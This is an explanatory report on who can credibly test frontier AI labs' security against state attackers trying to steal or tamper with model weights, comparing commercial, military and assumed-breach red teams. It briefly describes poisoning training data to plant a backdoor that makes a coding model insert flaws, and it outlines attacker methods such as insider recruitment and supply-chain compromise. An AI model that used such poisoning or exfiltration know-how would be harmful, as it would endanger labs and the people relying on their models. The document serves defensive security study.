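# Who can credibly test AI lab security against state attackers?

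## What would a credible test against a state attacker have to show?

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab's most valuable asset is the weights of its best model, which are the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine how it responds. They are stored in very large files, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Leading labs say that they protect their weights from theft, and the attackers who matter most are the intelligence services of the most capable states. Outsiders cannot check the labs' claim themselves, because a lab that published its defences in full would weaken them. They need someone to test the defences for them, and they need reasons to believe the tester.

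### Why a state would steal or alter a model

Stealing a model is far cheaper than making one. The American research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since surpassed by the labs' newer models. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief skips the research, the data collection and the months of computing. The thief still needs enough hardware to run the copy and knowledge of the model's architecture, which they might work out from the weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that whoever stole a closed model could remove its safeguards and would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that restrain the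 developer.

A lab's research methods are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND study, observes that stolen weights give an adversary a working capability at once, while a stolen training method helps with every later model if the adversary has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A major state is more likely than a criminal gang to have all three.

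A state attacker might tamper with a model as well as steal it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. In the paper's hypothetical 2028 scenario, Chinese operatives steal the credentials of engineers at an AI company, learn how it filters its training data, and flood public code repositories with text that will pass the filter. The resulting coding model inserts subtle flaws, but only into American software. The paper also cites a real experiment in which Anthropic researchers used just 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those models are small by current standards, so the number may not hold for frontier models.

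The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft set of requirements for defence against top state attackers, covers the integrity and availability of a lab's critical assets as well as their secrecy. Part of its reasoning is that once models can automate AI research, a state has a strong incentive either to acquire them or to stop its rivals from having them. A test that checked only whether intruders could steal the model weights would miss attempts to alter them.

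### What the public record shows

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have become public between then and early December 2026. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. These cases don't contradict the finding by Bengio and colleagues, who treat leakage and theft as separate routes.

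Several incidents in 2026 could be mistaken for theft of a model's weights. In April, unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release. The Substack essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* traces the lapse to a contractor's access. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group used information from a hack of Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The group was able to use the model, which is different from copying its weights.

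Then in September three American agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of copying American models' abilities through distillation. According to their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies sent millions of requests to the American models and trained their own models on the answers. Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability, but the weights never leave the lab.

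The lack of a known theft should give little comfort, because a successful state operation against a lab might never become public. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Companies also keep quiet about the intrusions they do discover. Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that the company told its staff and board that April but not the public, on the grounds that the intruder had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be an individual without government ties.

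### Red teams and the scale of attackers

Security professionals deal with this sort of ignorance by staging the attack themselves. A red team is a group of testers who, with an organisation's permission, imitate a real adversary to show where the organisation's defences fail. The two sides first agree on a time limit, a list of forbidden methods and a goal, such as copying a marked file out of the store that holds the weights. The team may try to get in through a reused password, an unpatched server or a plausible phone call to the help desk. It then works towards the goal, usually without most of the defenders knowing, and afterwards writes up its route so that the organisation can close it. For a lab that wants protection from serious criminals and from its own staff, RAND recommends an advanced version, with an elite outside team, substantial funding, access to designs and code, and tests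 of what an insider could do.

The test's credibility then depends on which adversary the team imitates. RAND rates attackers' strength on a five-step scale of "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. Each step describes a single operation, and the figures are rough upper limits.

| Level | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
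| OC2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates; also insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's own access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
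| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation, and the real difference may be larger. RAND notes that a state reuses tools and access it paid for long ago, so one more operation costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer. Of the 38 methods of stealing weights that RAND catalogued, eight were probably out of reach for attackers at OC3 and below but feasible at OC4 or OC5. Besides hacking, the catalogue includes bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins.

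The scale is based on expert judgement and is least reliable at the top levels, which matter most for state attackers. RAND interviewed 32 people, including six government security specialists and 14 senior staff of frontier labs, and they agreed much more closely about what attackers up to OC3 can do than about OC4 and OC5. Still, the scale is the field's common vocabulary, and it shows why a weak red team can refute a claim of security against states but cannot support one. Each level by definition includes the capacities of all the levels below it. If a team working at OC3 reaches the weights, an OC5 operation could reach them too, however little the testers resembled a foreign intelligence service. If the same team fails, the lab has learned something about its security against OC3 attackers and very little about its security against OC5.

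A state can attack repeatedly, which further weakens the evidence from a red team that tries once and fails. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 operations a year at OC4. Suppose each attempt on a lab had a one-in-ten chance of success and the attempts were independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

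At most, a credible test could show how likely a lab was to stop a named class of attacker on the date of the test, since both the lab and its attackers keep changing. Even RAND's fifth and highest security level requires only a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" of the most capable institutions. An honest test at that level might find that the frontier labs fall short. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly RAND's third level, which means they could probably stop an OC3 attacker but no one stronger. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and put in place.

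### Testing a lab is not testing a model

Governments already test a good deal of AI, but testing what a model can do doesn't show whether its developer can keep attackers out. On 23 July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that the two agencies measured how well the model could turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. It scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the best earlier model with downloadable weights. The assessment did not test whether an intruder could get into Moonshot's own network. Theft of the model's weights was hardly a concern, because the company planned to publish them within days.

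The more dangerous a model proves to be, the more its weights need protecting, and several labs' safety policies tie the level of security to the results of capability tests. An assessor can measure a model's skills by sending it tasks and scoring the answers, but to test the lab's security, an assessor must attack its networks, its buildings, its suppliers and perhaps its employees. Governments do far more testing of models than of labs. The term "red-teaming" makes the two easy to confuse. In AI it often means coaxing a model into harmful answers, so a lab may truthfully announce that outside experts have red-teamed its new model when nobody outside has tried to steal it.

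### Four conditions for a credible assessor

An assessor is any person or body, private or governmental, that tests a lab's security and reports a judgement. For that judgement to be useful to the rest of the world, the assessor has to meet four conditions.

A credible test must be able to imitate the attacker. Suppose a private firm has ten excellent testers, three months, a free hand from the lab, no stake in the outcome and permission to publish. If it fails to reach the model weights, that is good evidence that the lab is secure against a crime syndicate, but poor evidence that it is secure against a thousand specialists with a billion dollars. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says that no commercial service can fully simulate an operation on that scale.

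However skilled the testers are, they can't show that a lab would withstand methods they aren't allowed to use. Suppose a testing firm hires former intelligence officers who know how a foreign service would recruit one of the lab's engineers. The contract puts employees off limits, and criminal law forbids blackmail regardless of the contract. Even if the officers test everything else and find it sound, a foreign service, bound by neither restriction, could still target the engineer. *AI Security Priorities* says that organisations frequently limit what red teams may attack and give them too few resources.

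The assessor should also have no interest in the result. A firm that earns much of its income from one lab, and hopes to renew the contract, has a reason to soften its findings. A state agency may have a different motive. If its testers got in through an unknown flaw in widely used software, the agency might want to keep that flaw for its own spying and leave the most important finding out of the lab's report. Even if neither assessor lies, the test is less credible when outsiders cannot rule out such motives.

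Last, the assessor must be able to tell outsiders something they can rely on. Outsiders need assurance, which is justified confidence that a security claim is true, held by someone who did not do the testing. An intelligence agency might run a flawless operation against a lab, with full legal authority and no stake in the result, and then classify the outcome. For example, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party put part of their findings on Chinese AI models in a classified annex, and the public has to take that part on trust. Publishing the results of a lab test in full would not solve the problem, because a complete account of how the testers got in would help other attackers.

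## How far does a private red team fall short of a top state attacker?

A lab that wants outsiders to attack its defences will normally hire a private security firm, and plenty of firms already offer red-teaming for AI systems. Part of the gap between such a firm and an OC5 operation is money, which a rich lab could supply. The rest is mostly legal power and access built up over decades, which no client can buy for its testers.

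### What a commercial engagement buys

The best published figures for a demanding commercial test come from banking. The European Union requires its most important financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which professional testers imitate real attackers against the firm's live systems. A regulation from the European Commission (2025) requires the attack itself to last at least 12 weeks. BAUER GROUP's *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, a compliance guide to the regulation, gives a typical timeline of 9 to 14 months and a typical budget of €150,000 to €500,000. One company's guide is weak evidence for a market price, and an AI lab might well pay more than a bank. But even if the true budget were ten times higher, it would still be far below that of an OC5 operation.

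At an assumed rate of €1,500 per tester per day, a budget of €500,000 pays for about 333 days of work, or between five and six people for the 12 weeks. The lower figure of €150,000 pays for fewer than two. RAND's OC5 operation has a thousand people, who could do 333 days of work in about a third of a working day.

| | Commercial engagement | OC5 operation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Roughly two to six testers (estimated from the budget) | About 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge |
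| Duration | At least 12 weeks of attack, within 9 to 14 months overall | Years |
| Budget | €150,000 to €500,000 | Up to $1 billion |
| Zero-days | Few or none | A stock that the state has already found or bought |
| Interception of communications | Only on systems where the client can authorise it | The state's own powers and infrastructure |
| Human agents | Deceptive emails and calls to staff, if the contract allows them | Recruited, planted or coerced insiders |
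| Physical access | Agreed buildings, for an agreed period | Any place its agents can reach, including homes and suppliers |
| Tolerance of damage | Limits set by the client | Limits set by the state's own interests |
| Legal cover | The consent of whoever owns the system or building | The authority of its own government |

The banking tests take roughly as much time and money as an OC3 attack, the kind a crime syndicate might mount. A lab could go well beyond that. RAND's OC4 operation costs up to $10 million, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and AI hacking tools may let a small team do more of the work.

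The step from OC4 to OC5 would be much harder to buy. *AI Security Priorities* warns that people with OC5 expertise are scarce. Even a lab that found a thousand of them would lack the tapped cables, compromised suppliers and agents that a state already has in place. RAND's $1 billion for 1,000 people comes to $1 million each. Several years of pay and overheads would use up most of that, and acquiring the same access as a state would be an additional cost.

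A state can afford zero-days more easily than a private red team can. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists when an attacker uses it. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for zero-days that break into iPhones, roughly 9 to 13 times the upper figure for a whole banking test. Testers who bought one would also risk losing it the first time they used it, because the client's defenders might record the attack and work out the flaw. A state can spread the cost over many targets, but a testing firm could hardly do so because its clients would expect it to report the flaw to the software's maker.

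Private testers have to avoid damage that a state attacker might accept. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) tells the staff who oversee these tests to keep any effect on the business within the tested firm's "risk appetite", the harm it is prepared to accept. Contracts should also rule out destroying equipment, making uncontrolled changes to data and putting critical services at risk. These rules are sensible, and a lab would want them too. But suppose the testers find a flaw in the software that runs a training cluster, and using it might crash a training run that has cost tens of millions of dollars. They will stop and report the flaw, so nobody learns whether an intruder could have used it to reach the weights, or whether the lab's defenders would have noticed. A foreign service might also avoid crashing the run, for fear of discovery, but it could decide that the weights were worth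 the risk.

### The judgement in *AI Security Priorities*

According to *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), a lab can generally buy red-teaming that simulates OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, though often at a high price. No commercial service can fully simulate OC5 attackers, and *AI Security Priorities* concludes that existing tests give little assurance against them. It adds that the field has no common specification for an elite test, so each lab and its testers decide for themselves what counts as thorough.

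The word "some" probably reflects legal limits as well as limits of skill. RAND's OC4 attackers already have legal cover and the power to intercept communications. A private team might match their 100 people and $10 million, and so imitate the operations that rely on hacking, but it could not imitate those that rely on forcing a telephone company to cooperate.

The study behind the agenda drew on more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society. Its researchers first interviewed senior experts, then held a workshop where 14 participants refined and scored a list of priorities. Seven more experts rated how hard each priority would be to carry out. Writing specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance.

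That procedure determined only which subjects went into the agenda and how they ranked. Individual specialists then wrote the chapters, drawing on the workshop and their own knowledge. So the statement about OC5 is a judgement by a few well-placed authors, not a measurement or the result of a vote by 20 leaders.

Three of the twelve authors also have a commercial interest. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and security assessments to frontier labs and governments. Lahav and Nevo founded it and own shares. The agenda's disclosure statement lists the red-teaming specifications among the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market, and acknowledges that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND gave its independent reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to check whether the method or the recommendations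 favoured the authors with conflicts.

Lahav and RAND's Sella Nevo, a senior author of the new agenda, also co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, which produced the OC scale. Some of the people who judged that private testers fall short of OC5 therefore helped define OC5, so the two documents shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

It is unclear whether Irregular's commercial interests favour this judgement. A company that sells red-teaming gains nothing today by admitting that neither it nor any competitor can imitate the strongest attackers, though it might gain later if labs or governments responded by paying for a more ambitious kind of test. The judgement is credible mainly because the comparison above supports it without relying on Irregular's word, and anyone can check that private firms lack a state's legal powers.

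### What a client cannot consent to

Laws such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act and the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally make it a crime to enter a computer system without authorisation. A red team stays within the law because its client has agreed to the attack, but the client can only give permission for systems it has the right to control.

This restriction is serious for a frontier lab because other companies control much of what protects its weights. Labs rent much of their computing from cloud companies, which generally let customers attack the systems those customers run, but not the shared infrastructure underneath. A foreign intelligence service that took over that infrastructure might reach the weights without touching anything the lab controls. The lab's red team is not allowed to attempt this without the cloud company's permission.

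A private red team also needs permission to test a lab's suppliers. A lab may depend on an outside company to manage its logins or maintain its cooling systems, and attackers often prefer to target such companies because their defences are weaker. The supplier can refuse to take part. Even if it agrees, its servers may also hold data from other customers who haven't agreed to the test.

Employees' personal devices are harder to test. An engineer's own phone may hold the app that approves their work logins, which makes it an excellent target, but the lab cannot authorise an attack on a phone it doesn't own. The engineer can, but asking them would warn the person the testers want to surprise. Testers could ask all staff for permission months in advance, but some would refuse, and a foreign intelligence service could focus on those who did.

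Other laws protect communications in transit. A lab can let testers monitor much of its internal network, subject to its employees' privacy rights, but it can't authorise them to tap a telephone company's cables or read an engineer's private messages.

Physical testing faces the same difficulty. In September 2019, police in Iowa arrested two testers from the security firm Coalfire inside a county courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired them to test its buildings, but the county owned this one, and the sheriff held that the state had no right to authorise a break-in. The testers spent the night in jail despite carrying a contract and a letter of authorisation. Prosecutors dropped the charges some months later.

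Consent to testing can cover more companies when a law organises it. The European Commission expects some tests of banks to involve their technology suppliers. BAUER GROUP, a supplier, says in its guide that it is exempt from undergoing the tests itself but must still participate, presumably when its financial customers are tested. Without such a law, a lab has to negotiate with each supplier separately.

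Some limits, such as the law against blackmail, would remain even if every supplier agreed. Contracts for the European tests should also forbid testers from threatening or bribing employees. A foreign intelligence officer who does these things also breaks the law, but acts on the orders of a government that will not hand them over for trial.

### Do military red teams do better?

A government might be able to solve most of these problems, because it can pay for large teams, brief them on secret intelligence about foreign attackers, and let them attack networks it owns. The United States has tested its own armed forces this way for more than twenty years and has published some of the results.

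The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether weapons and networks work under realistic conditions. Congress ordered a programme of cyber assessments that began in fiscal 2003. Under this programme, the office pays for military red teams to attack the forces' own networks, usually during major exercises, and reports on how well the units cope.

In some respects these teams come closer to a state attacker than any private firm does. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts more than 70 assessments in the year to September 2025. Six were long campaigns in which red teams maintained access to military networks and used a foothold in one command's network to attack commands elsewhere in the world, much as a foreign service would. In nine other missions, teams tested the physical security of military sites and found weaknesses at several that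 would have let an intruder go on to attack the computers. The office also completed a multi-year assessment of how exposed the Air Force's research was to cyber threats in peacetime. Frontier labs face a similar problem, since their research is also at risk in peacetime.

But the teams also work under some of the same restrictions as private ones. Commanders allowed them only controlled, low-impact effects, because anything worse might have spoiled the training. The office has had to press the owners of sensitive networks to approve the teams' activities in time. The Army has begun what DOT&E calls a "full-spectrum" threat assessment of its own testing organisation, covering buildings, networks and people. No other service has yet done this. Even this assessment tests staff only through phishing (sending them deceptive messages), whereas a foreign intelligence service could also offer them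 money.

The teams are also short of people and skills. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* chapter from the same year calls for more trained red teams to meet growing demand, and says that testers need more expertise in cloud systems and in AI-based attack and defence, among other areas. These gaps would be especially serious if military testers were lent to a frontier lab, because its most valuable assets sit in large cloud-like clusters and its whole business is AI.

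DOT&E has described these problems since at least fiscal 2019, when its *Cyber Assessments* reported a "widening gap" between the abilities of the Pentagon's red teams and those of state attackers. Three years later, DOT&E wrote that persistent shortages of staff and resources limited its ability to test against teams portraying a state. In its fiscal 2023 report, it again asked for more red-team resources because commanders wanted more realistic exercises and attackers kept improving. Its fiscal 2024 *Test and Evaluation Resources* listed the same missing skills that appeared a year later and added that these gaps limited the Pentagon's understanding of how its systems would survive an attack by a rival of similar strength.

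The latest report also says that the red teams are finding it harder to break into military networks and stay there. This could mean that the networks have become safer, but it could equally mean that the teams have fallen behind and that a Chinese or Russian team would still get in. In response, the office recommends better resources for the teams. A lab whose hired testers failed to reach the weights would face the same uncertainty unless it knew how good the testers were.

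Sometimes nobody knows how far a test fell short of a top state attacker. In fiscal 2019 the Air Force ran a cyber test on a guided bomb, the Small Diameter Bomb II. According to DOT&E, the test lacked the documentation and engineering support needed to establish how sophisticated an attacker the testers had imitated. More than six years later, DOT&E still counts the bomb's cyber testing as a shortfall.

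The Pentagon has meanwhile cut the office that makes these judgements. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed nearly 100 civilian posts from it in 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional watchdog, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The cuts did not fall on the red teams, which belong to other parts of the military, but they left the Pentagon with fewer people to judge how well a red team imitates a state.

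The Pentagon office that reports shortages in military red teams also pays for them, so it has a reason to tell Congress that they need more money. But its complaints have been consistent for at least seven years, and an office that only wanted to look good would be unlikely to publish them. The Pentagon's record is weak evidence of what the state's best hackers could do, because military red teams are testers, and most of their members don't break into foreign networks for the NSA or US Cyber Command. The record does show that government ownership and a government budget aren't enough for a red team to imitate a top state attacker convincingly.

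### The case for private testers

One could object that a private red team doesn't need to match everything a state can do. A state can spend a billion dollars and use many zero-days on one target, but it has no reason to if it can get in by guessing a password. Rob Joyce, who then led the NSA's hacking unit, told a security conference in 2016 that attackers usually have easier, less risky and more productive routes than zero-days. If that is right, a private team that tries the ordinary routes is testing most of what a lab has to fear.

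State attackers sometimes use methods that a private red team could match. Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service had read the email of some of its senior leaders. The hackers tried common passwords on many accounts until they got into one, which belonged to an old test system and had no second login check. A competent private team, or even a talented amateur, could have found that account.

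The Pentagon's red teams also got into military networks, even though its testing office, DOT&E, considered them too weak to portray a state attacker. DOT&E wrote in its fiscal 2022 report that both these teams and advanced attackers readily evaded the defences around the networks. In fiscal 2023 tests, relatively simple attacks using radio signals caused critical disruptions to military missions.

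A private test can be very informative when the lab fails it. A lab that hasn't yet withstood a well-funded private team doesn't need an OC5 test to learn that it is vulnerable, and should probably spend its money on repairs first. Most frontier labs may be in this position today, since *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly RAND's third security level.

The argument is much weaker as a reason to trust a lab that passes. Known intrusions are a biased sample, because the public mostly hears about operations that somebody caught, and the cleverest are the hardest to catch. A state's choice of method also depends on the target. Russia's hackers guessed passwords because guessing worked. If a lab closed every ordinary route, an attacker who badly wanted its weights would move on to the expensive ones, which private testers can't follow.

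The other point in the private firms' favour is that some employ former government hackers, who know how a state plans an operation and what it would try first. These people may even be better than the government's own testers. DefenseScoop's *Rapid loss of talent contributing to DOD cyber shortfalls* reports that the Pentagon's test office blamed some of the department's cyber weaknesses in fiscal 2022 on how quickly skilled people were leaving for private industry, and a good private firm may now employ some of them.

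Former state operators who join a testing firm can bring only their skill. Their old employer keeps the zero-days and the tapped cables, and secrecy laws limit what the operators may reveal about its methods. A former operator may know exactly how their old service would have got into an engineer's phone, but at a testing firm they would need the engineer's permission to do it.

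## Can a test make up for what the testers lack?

A private red team can't recruit an engineer, collect a stock of zero-days or spend years inside a network, but the lab can give the team what a state would have gained by doing so. The lab can issue the testers an engineer's login, run their software on one of its servers and show them the plans of its defences. The test then starts from a position a state attacker might have reached, and measures what happens next. Security firms call this an assumed-breach test. It is the main answer to the finding that no firm can fully imitate an OC5 operation, though it leaves some important questions open.

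### What the lab would hand over

*AI Security Priorities* lists what a red team should receive for a test of security against OC5 attackers: insider credentials, network access that stands in for a zero-day, physical access to buildings, full knowledge of the system, and realistic intelligence about what adversaries can do. RAND had recommended something similar in 2024, adding that testers should generally get any other access or information they ask for if it lets them test a different part of the system.

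| What the testers receive | What it stands in for | What the test then cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Insider credentials | An employee whom a state has recruited, coerced or tricked | Whether staff would have refused or reported the approach |
| Network access | A zero-day that breaks into a server or laptop | Whether the break-in would have set off an alarm |
| Physical access | A burglary, or an agent among the cleaners | Whether guards and locks would have stopped the intruder |
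| Full knowledge of the system | Years of spying on the lab and its suppliers | Whether a state could have learned as much without being caught |
| Intelligence on real adversaries | A foreign service's own methods and experience | Whether attackers have methods that nobody has discovered |

European banks already do this in threat-led tests and call each piece of help a "leg-up". The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) justifies leg-ups on the grounds that real attackers may have months to prepare and ignore the legal and ethical limits that bind testers. The *TIBER-NO Leg-Up Guidance* (2023) from Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, matches each leg-up to the obstacle it removes. If the testers can't recruit an insider, the bank may plug in a spying device for them. If they have copied a scrambled password but lack the computing power to crack it, the bank may tell them the password, provided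 that a better-funded attacker could have cracked it.

The Norwegian rules also limit this help. The testers get a substitute for a zero-day only after they have tried several other ways in and failed. If employees keep ignoring the testers' phishing emails, a colleague who knows about the test may run the malicious program deliberately. This isn't allowed if the bank's filters blocked the program, because a real defence has worked. The bank may not hand over the final target. It also may not switch off its security controls, because the result would no longer describe the real bank.

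Giving testers one substitute for a zero-day would not be enough to simulate an attack by a top state, which can keep finding new flaws. RAND's highest security level therefore calls for eight independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. Reviewers test each layer separately, and if any one fails, they count the whole system as failing. A lab following this rule would have to place its testers behind each layer in turn, instead of letting them in once at the edge of the network.

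Intelligence on adversaries may be the hardest item to supply. In the bank tests, a specialist provider studies the likely attackers, and the red team bases its plan on the provider's report. A lab can buy similar research, but commercial researchers don't see everything that intelligence agencies see. Sharing the lab's secrets with the red team is risky, because a team that knows every defence is a good target for a foreign intelligence service. *AI Security Priorities* says that any specification should explain how to share such information safely, but leaves the method open.

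### Detection, containment and the last barriers

An assumed-breach test simulates only the attacker. Happe and Cito (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* that the testers carry out real hacking operations against the organisation's live network, and that the high cost keeps most organisations from doing this regularly.

At least one frontier lab, OpenAI, probably uses tests that assume an attacker has already broken in. *Security on the path to AGI*, published by OpenAI, says that the security firm SpecterOps continuously stages attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. SpecterOps' *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026) says the firm starts its red-team engagements from an assumed breach because getting in can use up much of the available time without showing what an intruder could do afterwards. SpecterOps sells these tests and so has an interest in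 recommending them, but its reasoning applies especially well to state attackers, because an attacker with years to try will probably get in somewhere.

The most direct results are two times defined in Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact*. Time to detection runs from a hostile action to an alert that staff can act on. Time to containment runs from that alert until the intruder can do nothing more. Suppose testers start with an engineer's login and need six hours to reach the model's weights and copy them out. If an alert comes after two hours and the defenders take another five to shut the testers out, the testers finish copying the weights an hour before they are contained, even though the lab detected them.

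An assumed-breach test can also examine the last barriers around the weights, which testers who started outside might never reach. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would keep the weights in "enclaves", closed-off sections of a network that has no connection to the outside world. A physical limit on the data leaving each enclave is supposed to prevent theft even if the other defences fail. To check this, a lab can put testers inside the enclave and ask them to get data out. RAND recommends such attempts from its fourth security level upwards, along with software placed alongside the weights that constantly tries to copy itself to the internet.

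Limits on outgoing data are unusual because a short test can reveal a good deal about a long attack. In one of RAND's examples, no more than 50 approved researcher accounts may each take out one gigabyte a month. Stealing a model of one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, would take 1,000 months through one account, or 20 months through all 50. RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy might still be useful, and advises labs to assume that the part worth stealing is at most a tenth of the full size. On that assumption, an attacker with all 50 accounts would need at most two months. Testers can check within days whether the limit works and whether any route avoids it.

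The enclaves would run only code that the lab has approved, but an attacker might still extract data by combining several permitted operations. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* acknowledges that current AI chips have no mechanism to stop this. Testers with permission to run approved code could spend their whole engagement looking for such combinations.

### The first break-in and the years that follow

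An assumed-breach test starts with the attacker already inside, so it doesn't measure how likely the first break-in is. Suppose a lab gives its engineers much safer laptops, which cuts the yearly chance that a particular attacker gets in from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. If an attacker who gets in has an even chance of reaching the weights, the yearly risk of theft falls from 40 per cent to 10 per cent, but the test would give the same result before and after the change.

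This omission matters less for the strongest attackers than for weaker ones, because the strongest may be almost certain to get in over several years whatever the lab does. It also matters to a lab deciding how to spend its security budget.

A more serious problem is that the test can't reproduce the patience of an OC5 attacker, who may work for years. The testers have a deadline, so they have to search the network quickly, which produces more unusual activity for defenders to notice. A lab that catches its testers within two days might still miss a spy who opens one file a week.

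According to the Norwegian guidance, testers who have got into a bank sometimes have to move data so slowly to avoid detection that they would run out of time. The bank may then give them a faster connection so the test can continue, but the test can't establish whether the defenders would have noticed the slow connection if it had stayed open for three years. A lab could reduce the difference in time between a test and a real attack, though not eliminate it, by keeping a small red team inside its network for a year or more.

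Giving testers access can also distort the measurement of how well defenders detect them. Norges Bank warns that defenders may look up the name on a new account, find that it belongs to a professional security tester, and watch the account closely. Or they may assume it is a harmless test account and ignore it. The bank recommends creating accounts through the normal process or reviving the account of someone who has just left.

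### How much a clean result is worth

A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how much the quality of a lab's testers affects the reassurance their test can give.

Suppose that, before the test, there is a 90 per cent chance that a state attacker has at least one usable path to the weights. A high figure seems reasonable because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Suppose also that the red team would have a 30 per cent chance of finding such a path if one existed.

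Now imagine 100 labs in this position, of which 90 have a usable path and ten do not. The team finds the path at 27 of the 90 labs and misses it at the other 63. It also finds nothing at the ten labs without a path, so 73 labs get a clean result. A lab with a clean result therefore still has a 63 in 73 chance of being vulnerable, or about 86 per cent.

A better team might find an existing path 80 per cent of the time. It would succeed at 72 of the 90 vulnerable labs and miss 18. Together with the ten secure labs, that makes 28 clean results, and 18 in 28 is about 64 per cent. In general, if *p* is the chance of a path before the test and *d* is the chance that the team would find it, the chance of a path after a clean result is:

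*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

So a clean result from the weaker team changes the chance that the lab is vulnerable very little, and even after a clean result from the stronger team, the lab is more likely than not to be vulnerable. For a clean result to bring that chance below 50 per cent, a team would have to find an existing path about 89 per cent of the time, and to bring it below 10 per cent, about 99 per cent of the time.

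The calculation assumes that the team reports every real path it finds and no false ones, and that the lab doesn't change in the meantime. It also depends on the 90 per cent and 30 per cent figures, and nobody has measured either. A lab could roughly estimate its testers' success rate by planting weaknesses and counting how many they find, but these may be easier to find than the ones a state would use.

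Repeating the test with more teams helps only to a limited extent. If seven teams, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, all found nothing, and their chances were independent, the figure would drop from 90 per cent to about 43 per cent. In practice the teams would work under the same laws and use similar methods, so they would tend to miss the same things and the figure would drop by less.

Granting the testers access makes the weaker team more like the stronger one, but it also changes what the test measures. If the testers start with an engineer's login, the 64 per cent is the chance that an attacker who already has such a login could reach the weights. It doesn't cover routes that need no login, such as equipment altered before delivery.

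### What the proposed specifications would fix

Outsiders can't judge a clean result unless they know what sort of team produced it. *AI Security Priorities* therefore proposes written specifications for each class of attacker from OC3 to OC5. These would state the team's size and expertise, the length of the test, the operating budget and the number of person-years of elite work. A large banking test might involve about one and a half person-years, compared with about 100 for RAND's OC4 operation. The agenda doesn't propose its own figures. It warns that vague requirements would let a lab underfund a test and still claim to have complied, while very rigid ones might lead labs to reject the specifications.

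The team would also need people who understand AI systems. Conventional testers may overlook the software that serves a model to users, the copies of the model saved during training, or an internal AI tool that could help an intruder work faster.

The specifications would list permitted tactics, including malware, deception of staff, physical intrusion and real or simulated human spying. They would also define when the red team could work without the security team's knowledge.

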